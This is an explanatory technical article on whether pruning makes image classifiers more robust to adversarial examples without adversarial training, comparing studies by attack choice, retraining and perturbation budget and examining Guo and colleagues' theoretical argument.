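# Does pruning make a neural network more robust without adversarial training? Retraining, attack choice and the conflicting evidence

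## Pruning, retraining and the measurement of robustness

Pruning removes parameters from a trained neural network, usually to reduce its size and the computation needed to run it. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. A network is adversarially robust if it still classifies inputs correctly after such changes. The standard way to make a network robust is to train it on adversarial examples, which is called adversarial training and takes considerable computing time. Some researchers have reported that pruning makes a network more robust without adversarial training, while others have reported that it makes a network less robust.

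Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed the evidence on pruning and on quantization (storing a network's numbers at lower precision) in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*. They tabulated eight pruning studies from 2018 to 2022, all of which used image classifiers and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Most of the eight involve adversarial training in at least part of the study. The review's summary of the effect of pruning alone draws on four of them. Wang and colleagues (2018) and Gui and colleagues (2019) found that pruning harmed robustness, while Guo and colleagues (2018) and Jordao and Pedrini (2021) found that it improved robustness.

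The reviewers thought the studies that found a benefit had considerably more experimental support, and they note that the Wang manuscript was never published because its evidence was not well enough grounded. Both studies that found a benefit retrained their networks after pruning, which the reviewers take as confirmation that skipping retraining badly weakens robustness. They also note that neither study ran PGD, a strong attack used in both studies that found harm, so the results are hard to compare.

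Four studies split evenly are weak evidence, and the two that use retraining are also the two with the missing attack. Separating the effects of retraining and attack choice requires knowing what retraining does to the weights, what each attack computes, and which networks each study compares.

### Removing weights and setting the rest

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, described the pruning method that became conventional. They train the dense network to the end, then score every weight and delete those below a threshold. Their score is the weight's absolute size, and they set the threshold for each layer as a multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights. They then retrain the remaining weights while keeping the deleted ones at zero. Pruning and retraining can be repeated to shrink the network in rounds.

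Repeated pruning and retraining cut AlexNet, a large image classifier of the time, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. This is a compression rate (original weights divided by weights kept) of 9, or about 89% sparsity. With retraining, accuracy began to fall when about a tenth of the connections remained, compared with about a third without it. A single round of pruning reached a compression rate of only 5 before accuracy fell. All of these results are for accuracy on clean images.

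The problem has a compact formal statement, which Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, give in their survey of pruning methods designed for robustness. Let $\theta$ be the $p$ parameters of the network and $s$ the desired sparsity, so that $k = \lfloor p(1-s) \rfloor$ parameters may stay. Pruning looks for a mask $m$ of zeros and ones that solves

$$\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

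where $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $L$ is the training loss on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Nobody can search all such masks for a network of realistic size, so practitioners fall back on rules of thumb, and weight magnitude is the most common. Only clean images enter this objective. A mask that solves it perfectly could still be a poor one for robustness.

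Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole units, such as an entire layer or a filter (one of the small pattern detectors that a convolutional layer slides across the image). Structured pruning leaves a smaller network that runs faster on ordinary hardware. Unstructured pruning generally preserves performance better at the same sparsity, but it sets weights to zero without changing the network's shape, so exploiting the sparsity requires special hardware. Sparsity can be imposed equally on every layer or only on the network as a whole. This choice can matter a good deal, because Han and colleagues found that convolutional layers tolerate less pruning than fully connected ones, and that the first layer tolerates the least.

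Once the mask is fixed, someone has to decide what values the surviving weights should take. One can leave them as they are, which is pruning without retraining. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, compare three ways of retraining them:

- Fine-tuning continues from the final trained values at a small, fixed learning rate (the size of each training update).
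- Weight rewinding puts the survivors back to the values they had at an earlier point in training, then repeats the rest of the original schedule from there.
- Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final values but repeats the original learning-rate schedule, with its larger early updates.

Both forms of rewinding gave better accuracy than fine-tuning in their experiments. A more drastic option is training from scratch, which keeps only the pruned architecture and starts again from initial weights. Han and colleagues advised against re-initializing, arguing that a trained network's features depend on each other and gradient descent may not find them again. Pavlitska and colleagues cite a later study that disputes this, in which pruned architectures trained from random weights did as well as or better than the pruning algorithms.

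"Retrained" is therefore a loose description. *Reproducibility Study* (2021), a replication of the rewinding comparison, fine-tuned a pruned ResNet for 72,000 steps, as many as the original training took, though it noted that such a long run would be unnecessary in practice. Han and colleagues spent 173 hours retraining the pruned AlexNet, against 75 hours training the original. After that much extra training, a pruned network differs from the original dense network in more than its missing weights. If it is more robust, the pruning may not be the cause. The natural control would be a dense network given the same extra training.

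### What an attacker may change

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation of why small input changes fool neural networks. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who shifts each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the unit's output by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Networks with many nearly linear parts are vulnerable for the same reason.

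Measuring robustness requires specifying how much the attacker may change the input. This limit, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed in some norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. The $L_0$ distance counts altered pixels. The $L_2$ distance is Euclidean length, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is $\epsilon = 8/255$ in $L_\infty$, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable, and a network may become more robust in one norm but less robust in another.

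Measuring robustness also requires specifying what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on another network and applies them to the target. The distinction matters a great deal for pruning, because the dense parent is an obvious network to build them on. Vora et al. (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, studied adversarial inputs crafted for base models and applied to their pruned versions, with no adversarial training, and reported that robustness stayed comparable to that of the base model. This is useful to anyone who deploys a pruned copy of a public network, but it is weaker evidence about attacks built on the pruned network itself.

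### Attacks with a fixed budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also due to Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the linear argument to a whole network. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes one step of full size along its sign:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is exact for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it is an approximation that gets worse as $\epsilon$ grows, because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$.

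Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any result outside the budget around the original image to the nearest point within it. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker may run it from several starts and keep the worst outcome for the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD should be the standard test. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured, with considerable experimental support, that no attack relying on gradients alone would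 do much better.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. This ten-point spread, due only to the choice of attack, is easily enough to hide or reverse a modest difference between two networks. The gap was much wider for networks they trained on FGSM examples at large budgets, which learned to handle those examples but showed no robustness to PGD. They also mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.7$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The network's true robust accuracy must be lower, because any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey.

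PGD has since become a minimum requirement in related work on making networks both pruned and robust. Piras and colleagues list 26 methods for doing this, all of which were evaluated with PGD. Nine were also evaluated with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and has no settings for the evaluator to tune.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

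Minimum-norm attacks turn the problem around: they let the size of the change vary and look for the smallest one that alters the prediction.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear around the current point. For a linear classifier, the shortest path to a different label is a straight line to the nearest decision boundary, and a formula gives its length and direction. DeepFool takes that step, linearizes again at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but the perturbations it finds are small in practice.

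The Carlini–Wagner attack hands the job to a general-purpose optimizer. In its $L_2$ version it minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $f$ is a function that drops to zero or below exactly when the network assigns the label the attacker wants. The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner used up to 10,000 optimization steps for each value of $c$, so the attack is slow, but it is hard to resist. They built it to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks succeeded on every image.

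Distillation shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, which a better attack may lower. Gradient masking is a common cause of misleadingly good results. The gradients vanish or point the wrong way, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. An FGSM result alone cannot rule this out. Carlini–Wagner is a much stronger attack than FGSM, so a study that used it may still have tested its networks rigorously without PGD.

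### Two kinds of score

Fixed-budget attacks produce robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Minimum-norm attacks produce an average distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it as

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

where $D$ is the test set and $\hat r(x)$ is the smallest perturbation the attack found for image $x$. A score of 0.02 means that changes of about 2% of the image's own length suffice on average. This score depends on the attack as well. For one small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepFool put it at 0.2 and FGSM at 1.0. FGSM had overstated the network's robustness fivefold.

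The two scores can give different results for the same pair of networks. Suppose that a change of 1/255 is enough to flip a dense network's prediction on every image, and that after pruning it takes 2/255. The average distance has doubled, but robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero for both networks, so a study that reported only that number would show no effect of pruning. This floor effect is a concern for networks trained without adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues had an MNIST network with 99.2% accuracy on clean digits, and FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.3$ reduced it to 6.4%, which leaves little room for a comparison under PGD, a stronger attack. Testing at several budgets, including small ones, avoids the problem.

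Clean accuracy also affects robust accuracy and average DeepFool distance differently. An image that the network already misclassifies counts against robust accuracy before any attack begins, so a pruned network that has lost ten points of clean accuracy may have lower robust accuracy for that reason alone. DeepFool measures the distance to the nearest change in the network's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. A network that gave every image the same label would have no decision boundary to cross, so it would score as infinitely robust. If clean accuracy is ignored, robust accuracy is therefore biased against heavily pruned networks, while average distance may overstate their robustness.

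*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning (training by reward), proves that pruning alone can only improve certified robustness, a mathematically guaranteed bound on the damage an attacker can do. The theorem does not apply to networks retrained after pruning, because training updates can enlarge the remaining weights and loosen the bound again. In the study's experiments with a simulated hopping robot, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights had been removed, after which the robot's ordinary performance deteriorated.

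### What it means to leave out adversarial training

Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimizes the loss at the worst point within the budget around each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In practice, adversarial training uses PGD to search for the inner maximum at every training step, against the current state of the network. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM, which takes less compute, and reduced a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error between 86% and 91%.

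The training objective of a naturally trained network contains no term for how the network behaves near an image, and retraining on clean images doesn't add one. Any robustness that pruning adds would then have to be a side effect. There is some reason to expect pruning to reduce robustness instead, because Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks trained only on clean images resisted single-step attacks better than smaller ones. However, they trained networks of different widths from scratch, whereas a pruned network inherits its weights from a larger one.

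### Three different comparisons

To show that pruning improves robustness, a study should compare the pruned network with its dense parent. It should use the same attack at the same budget on both, computing the attack separately for each network. Much of the literature does not report this comparison.

Many studies compare the pruned network with an ordinary network of the same size that was small from the beginning. This is the right comparison for an engineer with a fixed memory limit, but a pruned network can be more robust than the small one and still less robust than the network it was pruned from. Pavlitska and colleagues report two studies in which pruned networks were clearly more robust than compact ones of similar size, though both studies used adversarial training. They conclude overall that pruning within limits may preserve or even improve robustness, especially for networks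 of equal size.

Other results compare a pruned network before and after retraining. The reviewers observe that most networks were more robust once retrained. Some of this gain is expected, because retraining restores clean accuracy, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The comparison shows that retraining repairs damage, but not whether the retrained network is more or less robust than its unpruned parent.

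Suppose a dense network has a robust accuracy of 40%. Pruning lowers this to 25%, and retraining raises it to 35%. An ordinary network of the same size as the pruned one reaches 30%. A paper could correctly report that retraining added ten points, or that pruning and retraining gave a network five points more robust than an ordinary one of the same size, even though the pruned network is still five points less robust than the dense one.

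## Early studies that found pruning harmful

Luyu Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018) were, as far as they knew, the first to attack pruned networks. Their short manuscript, *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, from the workshop track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares naturally trained pruned networks directly with the dense networks they were pruned from.

For MNIST they trained a network with three convolutional layers for ten epochs (passes through the training data), pruned it in a single step, and then retrained the surviving weights for another ten epochs. For CIFAR-10 they used a 28-layer wide residual network and did not restate the schedule. They almost certainly retrained there too, because their introduction describes fine-tuning as part of pruning, and a network that had just lost 94% of its weights would be unlikely to classify 94.7% of clean images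 correctly without retraining.

They pruned by magnitude in two ways. In weight pruning, they ranked all the weights in the network together and deleted the smallest. In filter pruning, they ranked whole filters by the average absolute size of their weights and deleted the lowest-ranked. In each case they kept the smallest network that had lost essentially no clean accuracy. The table gives these networks' accuracy in percent.

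| Network | Clean images | FGSM, small budget | FGSM, middle budget | FGSM, large budget | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 99.0 | 70.3 | 30.4 | 13.6 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, 98% pruned by weight | 99.0 | 47.1 | 11.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 75% pruned by filter | 98.8 | 52.8 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, dense | 95.2 | 66.1 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 94% pruned by weight | 94.7 | 54.9 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
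| CIFAR-10, 60% pruned by filter | 94.5 | 49.9 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 |

The MNIST budgets were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 results are labelled with the same three budgets, but the text and chart use a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, so those labels may have been copied by mistake. Either way, the dense and pruned networks in each column faced the same attack.

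Luyu Wang and colleagues found large and consistent harm under FGSM. Their weight-pruned MNIST network matched its parent on clean images but lost 23 points at the smallest attack budget, so a loss of clean accuracy cannot explain the drop. Their PGD results don't add evidence of harm, because the 40-step attack on MNIST defeated the dense network almost as completely as the pruned ones, leaving little room for a difference to appear. Pavlitska and colleagues criticize the studies that found a benefit for not reporting PGD results, but the evidence of harm in this study doesn't come from PGD either.

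The authors also tried an attack by Papernot and colleagues that needs only the target's predictions, not its gradients. They report that it hurt the pruned MNIST networks more than their parent. That is true of the filter-pruned network, which scored 52.6% against the parent's 59.6%, but the weight-pruned network scored 59.2%, a difference of about 40 images in a test set of 10,000. Under FGSM, the weight-pruned network had done far worse than its parent. Pruning may have made a single gradient step more effective without bringing adversarial examples much closer, but one black-box result is weak evidence for that.

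The choice of networks further limits the finding. The study kept only the smallest network that preserved accuracy, so it tested just one pruned, naturally trained network per method and dataset. The weight-pruned networks had compression rates of 50 and about 17, and the study gives no comparable results for lighter pruning. Guo and colleagues reported the opposite effect the same year in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), and one of the NIPS reviewers complained that their paper did not address the conflict.

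### A baseline without its dense parent

The other study that the reviewers count as negative, *Adversarially Trained Model Compression* (Gui, Yu and colleagues, 2019), had a different purpose. It proposed a method, ATMC, that trains a network on adversarial examples while capping its number of non-zero parameters. ATMC writes each layer's weights as a product of two sparse matrices plus a sparse correction.

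Their evidence on pruning alone comes from a baseline they call non-adversarial pruning. They trained a dense network, kept only its largest weights, and fine-tuned those on the training set until convergence, with no defence at any stage. The two studies that found a benefit also retrained their pruned networks, so whether a study retrained cannot explain the conflicting results.

Gui and colleagues ran the baseline on four network and dataset pairs: LeNet on MNIST, a ResNet with 21 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network on STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) and a wide ResNet on SVHN (photographed house numbers). Their main attack was IFGSM, which uses the same update as PGD. They used 16 steps with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, but only 3 steps on the other datasets. The budgets there were 0.06 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.03 for STL-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is about 15/255,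 nearly twice the usual one.

They published exact figures for CIFAR-10, again in percent. WRM is an iterative attack that measures changes in the $L_2$ norm.

| Weights kept | Compression rate | Clean images | FGSM | IFGSM | WRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 93.7 | 33.0 | 9.3 | 79.3 |
| 5% | 20 | 93.6 | 32.7 | 8.3 | 77.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 92.2 | 21.3 | 2.9 | 63.0 |
| 0.7% | 143 | 89.8 | 13.5 | 1.6 | 47.6 |
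| 0.3% | 333 | 84.4 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 27.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 79.6 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 18.4 |

Reducing the network from 10% of its weights to 5% made little difference. Reducing it from 5% to 1% lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, but accuracy fell 11 points under FGSM and 14 under WRM, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed most of the damage. The IFGSM results show the same pattern, but the values are so close to zero that the differences deserve less weight.

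The published figures do not include the dense parent's accuracy under attack, so they don't show whether removing the first 90% of its weights helped or hurt robustness. Its clean accuracy was 93.67%, the same as that of the network with a tenth of its weights. The charts do have dashed lines for the "original model", which the authors describe as uncompressed and undefended, but the lines for attacked accuracy more likely belong to adversarially trained dense networks. The authors say the ATMC networks come very close to the dashed lines, under attack as well as on clean images. On CIFAR-10 the ATMC networks kept up to 75.5% accuracy under IFGSM, while no undefended network in the published figures reached 11%.

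The authors conclude that "naive compression can significantly compromise robustness". Most of the comparisons behind this are with adversarially trained networks, so the gap reflects the lack of adversarial training at least as much as the removal of weights. One comparison is between the pruned baseline and the original network, neither of which had adversarial training. For a handful of images, the authors increased the strength of IFGSM until each network failed, and the pruned baseline failed first. Since the pruned networks in the appendix examples kept only between about 0.3% and 3% of their weights, this is evidence of harm from extreme pruning, on a few images.

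### Pruning as part of a defence

In *Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation* (2018), Siyue Wang, Xiao Wang and colleagues used pruning to protect networks against adversarial attacks. They trained a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each of 20 rounds, they removed 10% of the remaining weights in the fully connected layers and 5% in the convolutional layers, then retrained the network. The final networks were seven times smaller and, they report, had lost no accuracy on clean images.

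The next table gives the attacks' success rates in percent on 1,000 images, computed separately for each network. Here a lower number means a more robust network. BIM is another name for IFGSM, and in a targeted attack the attacker has to make the network output one particular wrong label.

| Attack | MNIST, dense | MNIST, pruned | CIFAR-10, dense | CIFAR-10, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 84.6 | 70.3 |
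| FGSM, budget 0.25 | 45.6 | 20.2 | 87.1 | 80.9 |
| Targeted BIM, budget 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 63.6 | 25.3 |
| Targeted BIM, budget 0.25 | 39.6 | 31.3 | 65.7 | 19.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.6 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 85.0 |

Pruning alone lowered the attack success rate in every row, including those for iterative attacks. On CIFAR-10, it also raised the average size of the change needed for the Carlini–Wagner attack from 2.06 to 3.55. Taken at face value, these results show that pruning and retraining improved robustness without any adversarial training. They were published in the same year as the first report of harm.

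There are reasons to doubt this evidence. BIM's success rate against the pruned CIFAR-10 network fell from 25.3% to 19.3% when the budget rose from 0.1 to 0.25. An attack that works properly cannot become less successful with a larger budget, because any change allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.25. BIM was therefore missing adversarial examples that it had found with the smaller budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack may also have fallen short, with a success rate of 85%, because it stopped too early. Siyue Wang and colleagues ran it for only 100 iterations, while its inventors had used up to 10,000. Stopping early also tends to make the attack overstate the distance to an adversarial example.

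The second part of the defence, multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant, is a clear case of gradient masking. It makes the network more confident but changes its predicted labels little, if at all. On CIFAR-10, it reduced FGSM's success rate at a budget of 0.1 from 70.3% to 24.6%, and the average size of the FGSM perturbation from 5.43 to 1.42. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget unless the gradient at that pixel is exactly zero or the pixel is already at the edge of its range, so the gradient must have vanished on many images. BIM's success rate rose from 25.3% to 43.4%. Pruning alone left the FGSM perturbation at 5.43, the same as for the dense network, so vanishing gradients do not explain pruning's effect on FGSM.

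Pruning helped most against an attacker who didn't have the pruned network. Carlini–Wagner examples built on the dense CIFAR-10 network fooled the pruned one only 18.6% of the time. Such examples lie just across the dense network's decision boundary, so a slight shift in that boundary can make them fail. An attacker who pushed them further past the boundary might well do better.

Luyu Wang's group and Siyue Wang's group therefore disagree about FGSM, the only attack that both used on dense and pruned networks that still had accuracy to lose. Both groups retrained their pruned networks. The amount of pruning could explain part of the difference, since a compression rate of 7 is much milder than 17 or 50. It can't explain all of it, because the CIFAR-10 network that lost only 60% of its parameters, in whole filters, was the least robust of the three in its table. The groups' dense CIFAR-10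 networks also differed in clean accuracy, which was 80% for Siyue Wang's and 95.2% for Luyu Wang's.

### Fewer parameters, less robustness?

Luyu Wang and colleagues suspected that pruning makes a network less robust by reducing its capacity, meaning the complexity of the functions it can represent. They did not test this explanation and took the premise from two earlier papers on networks of different sizes.

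The theoretical case against pruning comes from Mądry and colleagues. Classifying images robustly takes a more complicated boundary than classifying them correctly, because the network has to separate the whole region of allowed changes around each image, not just the images themselves. When Mądry's team trained very small networks on PGD examples, the networks assigned every image to the same class, though the same networks could learn the task from clean images. This argument applies to networks trained to be robust, not to naturally trained ones.

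Size has a small measured effect on the robustness of networks with standard training. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a ResNet ten times wider, and its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 32.7% under FGSM and from 1.2% to 4.1% under seven-step PGD. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarizes their experiments as showing that PGD reduces the accuracy of standard networks to zero at any capacity, which is roughly right. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio added two blocks of layers to a large ImageNet classifier. With standard training, its accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 8 rose from 27.2% to 30.0%.

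Pruning lowered the accuracy of Luyu Wang's CIFAR-10 networks by 18 to 21 points at the largest FGSM budget. That is several times the difference that a tenfold change in width made in networks trained from scratch, so a shortage of parameters probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The network that kept 40% of its parameters also did worse than the one that kept 6%, the reverse of what we would expect if the shortage were the cause. On MNIST, networks that kept more parameters did better, as expected.

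Gui and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they also pruned adversarially trained networks to the same parameter counts and retrained them adversarially. With 213,547 parameters, the baseline without adversarial training had 2.9% accuracy under the IFGSM attack. Its adversarially trained counterpart had 69.0%, and its accuracy on clean images was two points lower than the baseline's. An adversarially trained network with only 22,161 parameters had 45.3% accuracy under attack, nearly five times that of the baseline with 2.1 million parameters. A pruned network can therefore be far more robust than clean training makes it.

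Luyu Wang and colleagues' results for adversarially trained networks are consistent with this, and these networks keep enough accuracy under PGD to compare dense and pruned versions. On MNIST, a PGD-trained network had 92.5% accuracy under PGD when dense and 90.6% after losing 94% of its weights. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 47.1% for the dense network, 47.3% after weight pruning by 70%, and 47.8% after filter pruning by 50%. On MNIST, though, removing 65% of the parameters by pruning filters left too little capacity, and accuracy under PGD fell to 75.4%.

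A weaker version of the explanation could still hold, in which clean training may settle on less robust solutions when few weights are available, even though better ones exist. The steady decline in Gui's baseline and the small advantage of wide networks are both consistent with this. Parameter count is still a poor guide to robustness across designs. In the same study, an ordinary MobileNet (a network designed to be small) with 7.1 million parameters and no defence kept 7.9% accuracy under IFGSM, slightly less than the pruned ResNet with 1.1 million.

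Sparsity alone does not make a network robust either. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their adversarially trained MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. They tried to build this and the network's other visible features into new networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled these networks on every test image.

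## Guo and colleagues, 2018: sparse networks reported as more robust

Luyu Wang's group had tested one naturally trained pruned network for each method and dataset. Guo and colleagues, at Intel Labs China and Tsinghua University, instead tested their networks throughout pruning, from the dense original to a network with almost no weights left. They found that robustness rose with sparsity up to a point and then collapsed. They also gave a mathematical argument for the rise, starting with linear classifiers.

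### Pruning a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a class from the sign of the sum, $w \cdot x$. To change the prediction, an attacker has to push this sum past zero. With an $L_\infty$ budget, the best attack shifts every input by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight. This changes the sum by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the total of the absolute weights. With an $L_2$ budget, the best attack shifts each input in proportion to its weight, which changes the sum by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $w$. The distances from $x$ to the decision boundary are therefore

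$$d_\infty = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d_2 = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Pruning changes both the numerator and the denominator. For example, we can delete the three small weights from $w = (3, 1, 1, 1)$, with the input $x = (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$.

| Weights | $w \cdot x$ | $\|w\|_1$ | $\|w\|_2$ | $L_\infty$ distance | $L_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3.6 | 6 | 3.46 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
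| Pruned: (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pruned classifier is more robust in $L_\infty$ and slightly less robust in $L_2$. The three small weights contributed only a sixth of the sum but accounted for half of the change an $L_\infty$ attacker could make to it, because that attacker can shift every input by the full budget. The $L_2$ attacker already concentrated its changes on the input with the large weight, so deleting the small weights made little difference.

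However, the $L_\infty$ gain depends on the input. For $x = (0.2, 1, 1, 1)$, the dense classifier has the same sum and the same two distances as before, but pruning reduces both distances to 0.2. Deleting a weight increases the $L_\infty$ distance only if its input supports the prediction less than the weighted average input does. Magnitude pruning uses only the weights' sizes, so it can't guarantee this.

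Guo and colleagues state the linear result for a whole dataset. Their score $r_\infty$ is accuracy under FGSM, and $r_2$ is the average $L_2$ distance that DeepFool finds, with zero for any image the classifier already gets wrong. The zero prevents a network that has stopped working from earning a high score. For two equally common classes, each classified with accuracy $t$, they prove that

$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w \cdot (\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})}{\|w\|_2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w \cdot (\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})}{\epsilon\,\|w\|_1}$$

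where $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the average correctly classified images of the two classes. At a given accuracy, $r_2$ is highest when $w$ points along the difference between the averages. That difference usually involves many pixels, so sparsity has no advantage. The expression on the right is highest when all the weight sits on the one pixel where the averages differ most, so it does favour sparse classifiers.

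But it is only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, so a sparse classifier may have a higher limit without being any more robust. The limit is also uninformative when the average image lies further than $\epsilon$ from the boundary, because it then exceeds the clean accuracy $t$, which no attack can raise under normal conditions. Guo and colleagues also prove limits for classifiers with more than two classes, but these are only upper limits for both scores, and the proof needs two further assumptions about FGSM.

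Their experiments with linear classifiers agreed with the theory. They trained ten classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with an average accuracy of 99.17%. They then deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights, retrained, and repeated this 16 times, until 99.74% of the weights were gone. Each classifier started with 784 weights, one for each pixel in an MNIST image, and ended with about two.

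Accuracy under FGSM rose with sparsity. The $L_2$ distance stayed about the same or fell slightly, and it began to fall much earlier than clean accuracy. The first round of pruning reduced the average DeepFool distance from 2.010 to 2.001, a tiny drop but larger than the variation between the ten classifiers. The classifiers for all ten digits behaved the same way.

### The theorem for deep networks

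A deep network gives each class $k$ a score $g_k(x)$ and predicts the class with the highest score, $\hat y$. The margin is the gap between that score and a rival's. The local Lipschitz constant, $L_k$, is the most that this gap can change per unit of change in the input, anywhere within a distance $R$ of $x$. An attacker who wants to close the gap must change the input by at least the margin divided by $L_k$. Guo and colleagues take from earlier work the result that no change smaller than

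$$\gamma = \min\left\{\min_{k \ne \hat y}\frac{g_{\hat y}(x) - g_k(x)}{L_k},\; R\right\}$$

can alter the prediction. For a linear classifier, the inner fraction is the distance to the boundary from the worked example.

Their Theorem 3.3 concerns $L_k$. It applies to networks of fully connected layers with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their summed input is negative. Start with fixed, non-zero weights $W'_j$ in each layer $j$. Delete each weight in layer $j$ at random with probability $\alpha_j$, independently of the others, but leave the output layer $d$ intact. For $L_2$ attacks, the expected constant then satisfies

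$$\mathbb{E}[L_k] \le c\,\big(1 - \eta(\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_{d-1}; x)\big), \qquad c = \|w_{\hat y} - w_k\|_2 \prod_{j=1}^{d-1} \|W'_j\|_F$$

where $w_k$ contains the output weights for class $k$, $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights, and $\eta$ increases with every $\alpha_j$. The $L_\infty$ version has the same form with different norms. More deletion lowers the bound on sensitivity, from which Guo and colleagues infer that a network with parameters to spare should become more robust as it becomes sparser.

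That inference leaves out the margin. Deleting half the weights of the four-weight classifier at random lowers its expected sensitivity, $\|w\|_1$, from 6 to 3, but it also lowers the expected margin, $w \cdot x$, from 3.6 to 1.8. Halving all the weights of an output layer likewise halves both quantities, yet it leaves the prediction on every possible input unchanged, so lower sensitivity alone is not evidence of robustness.

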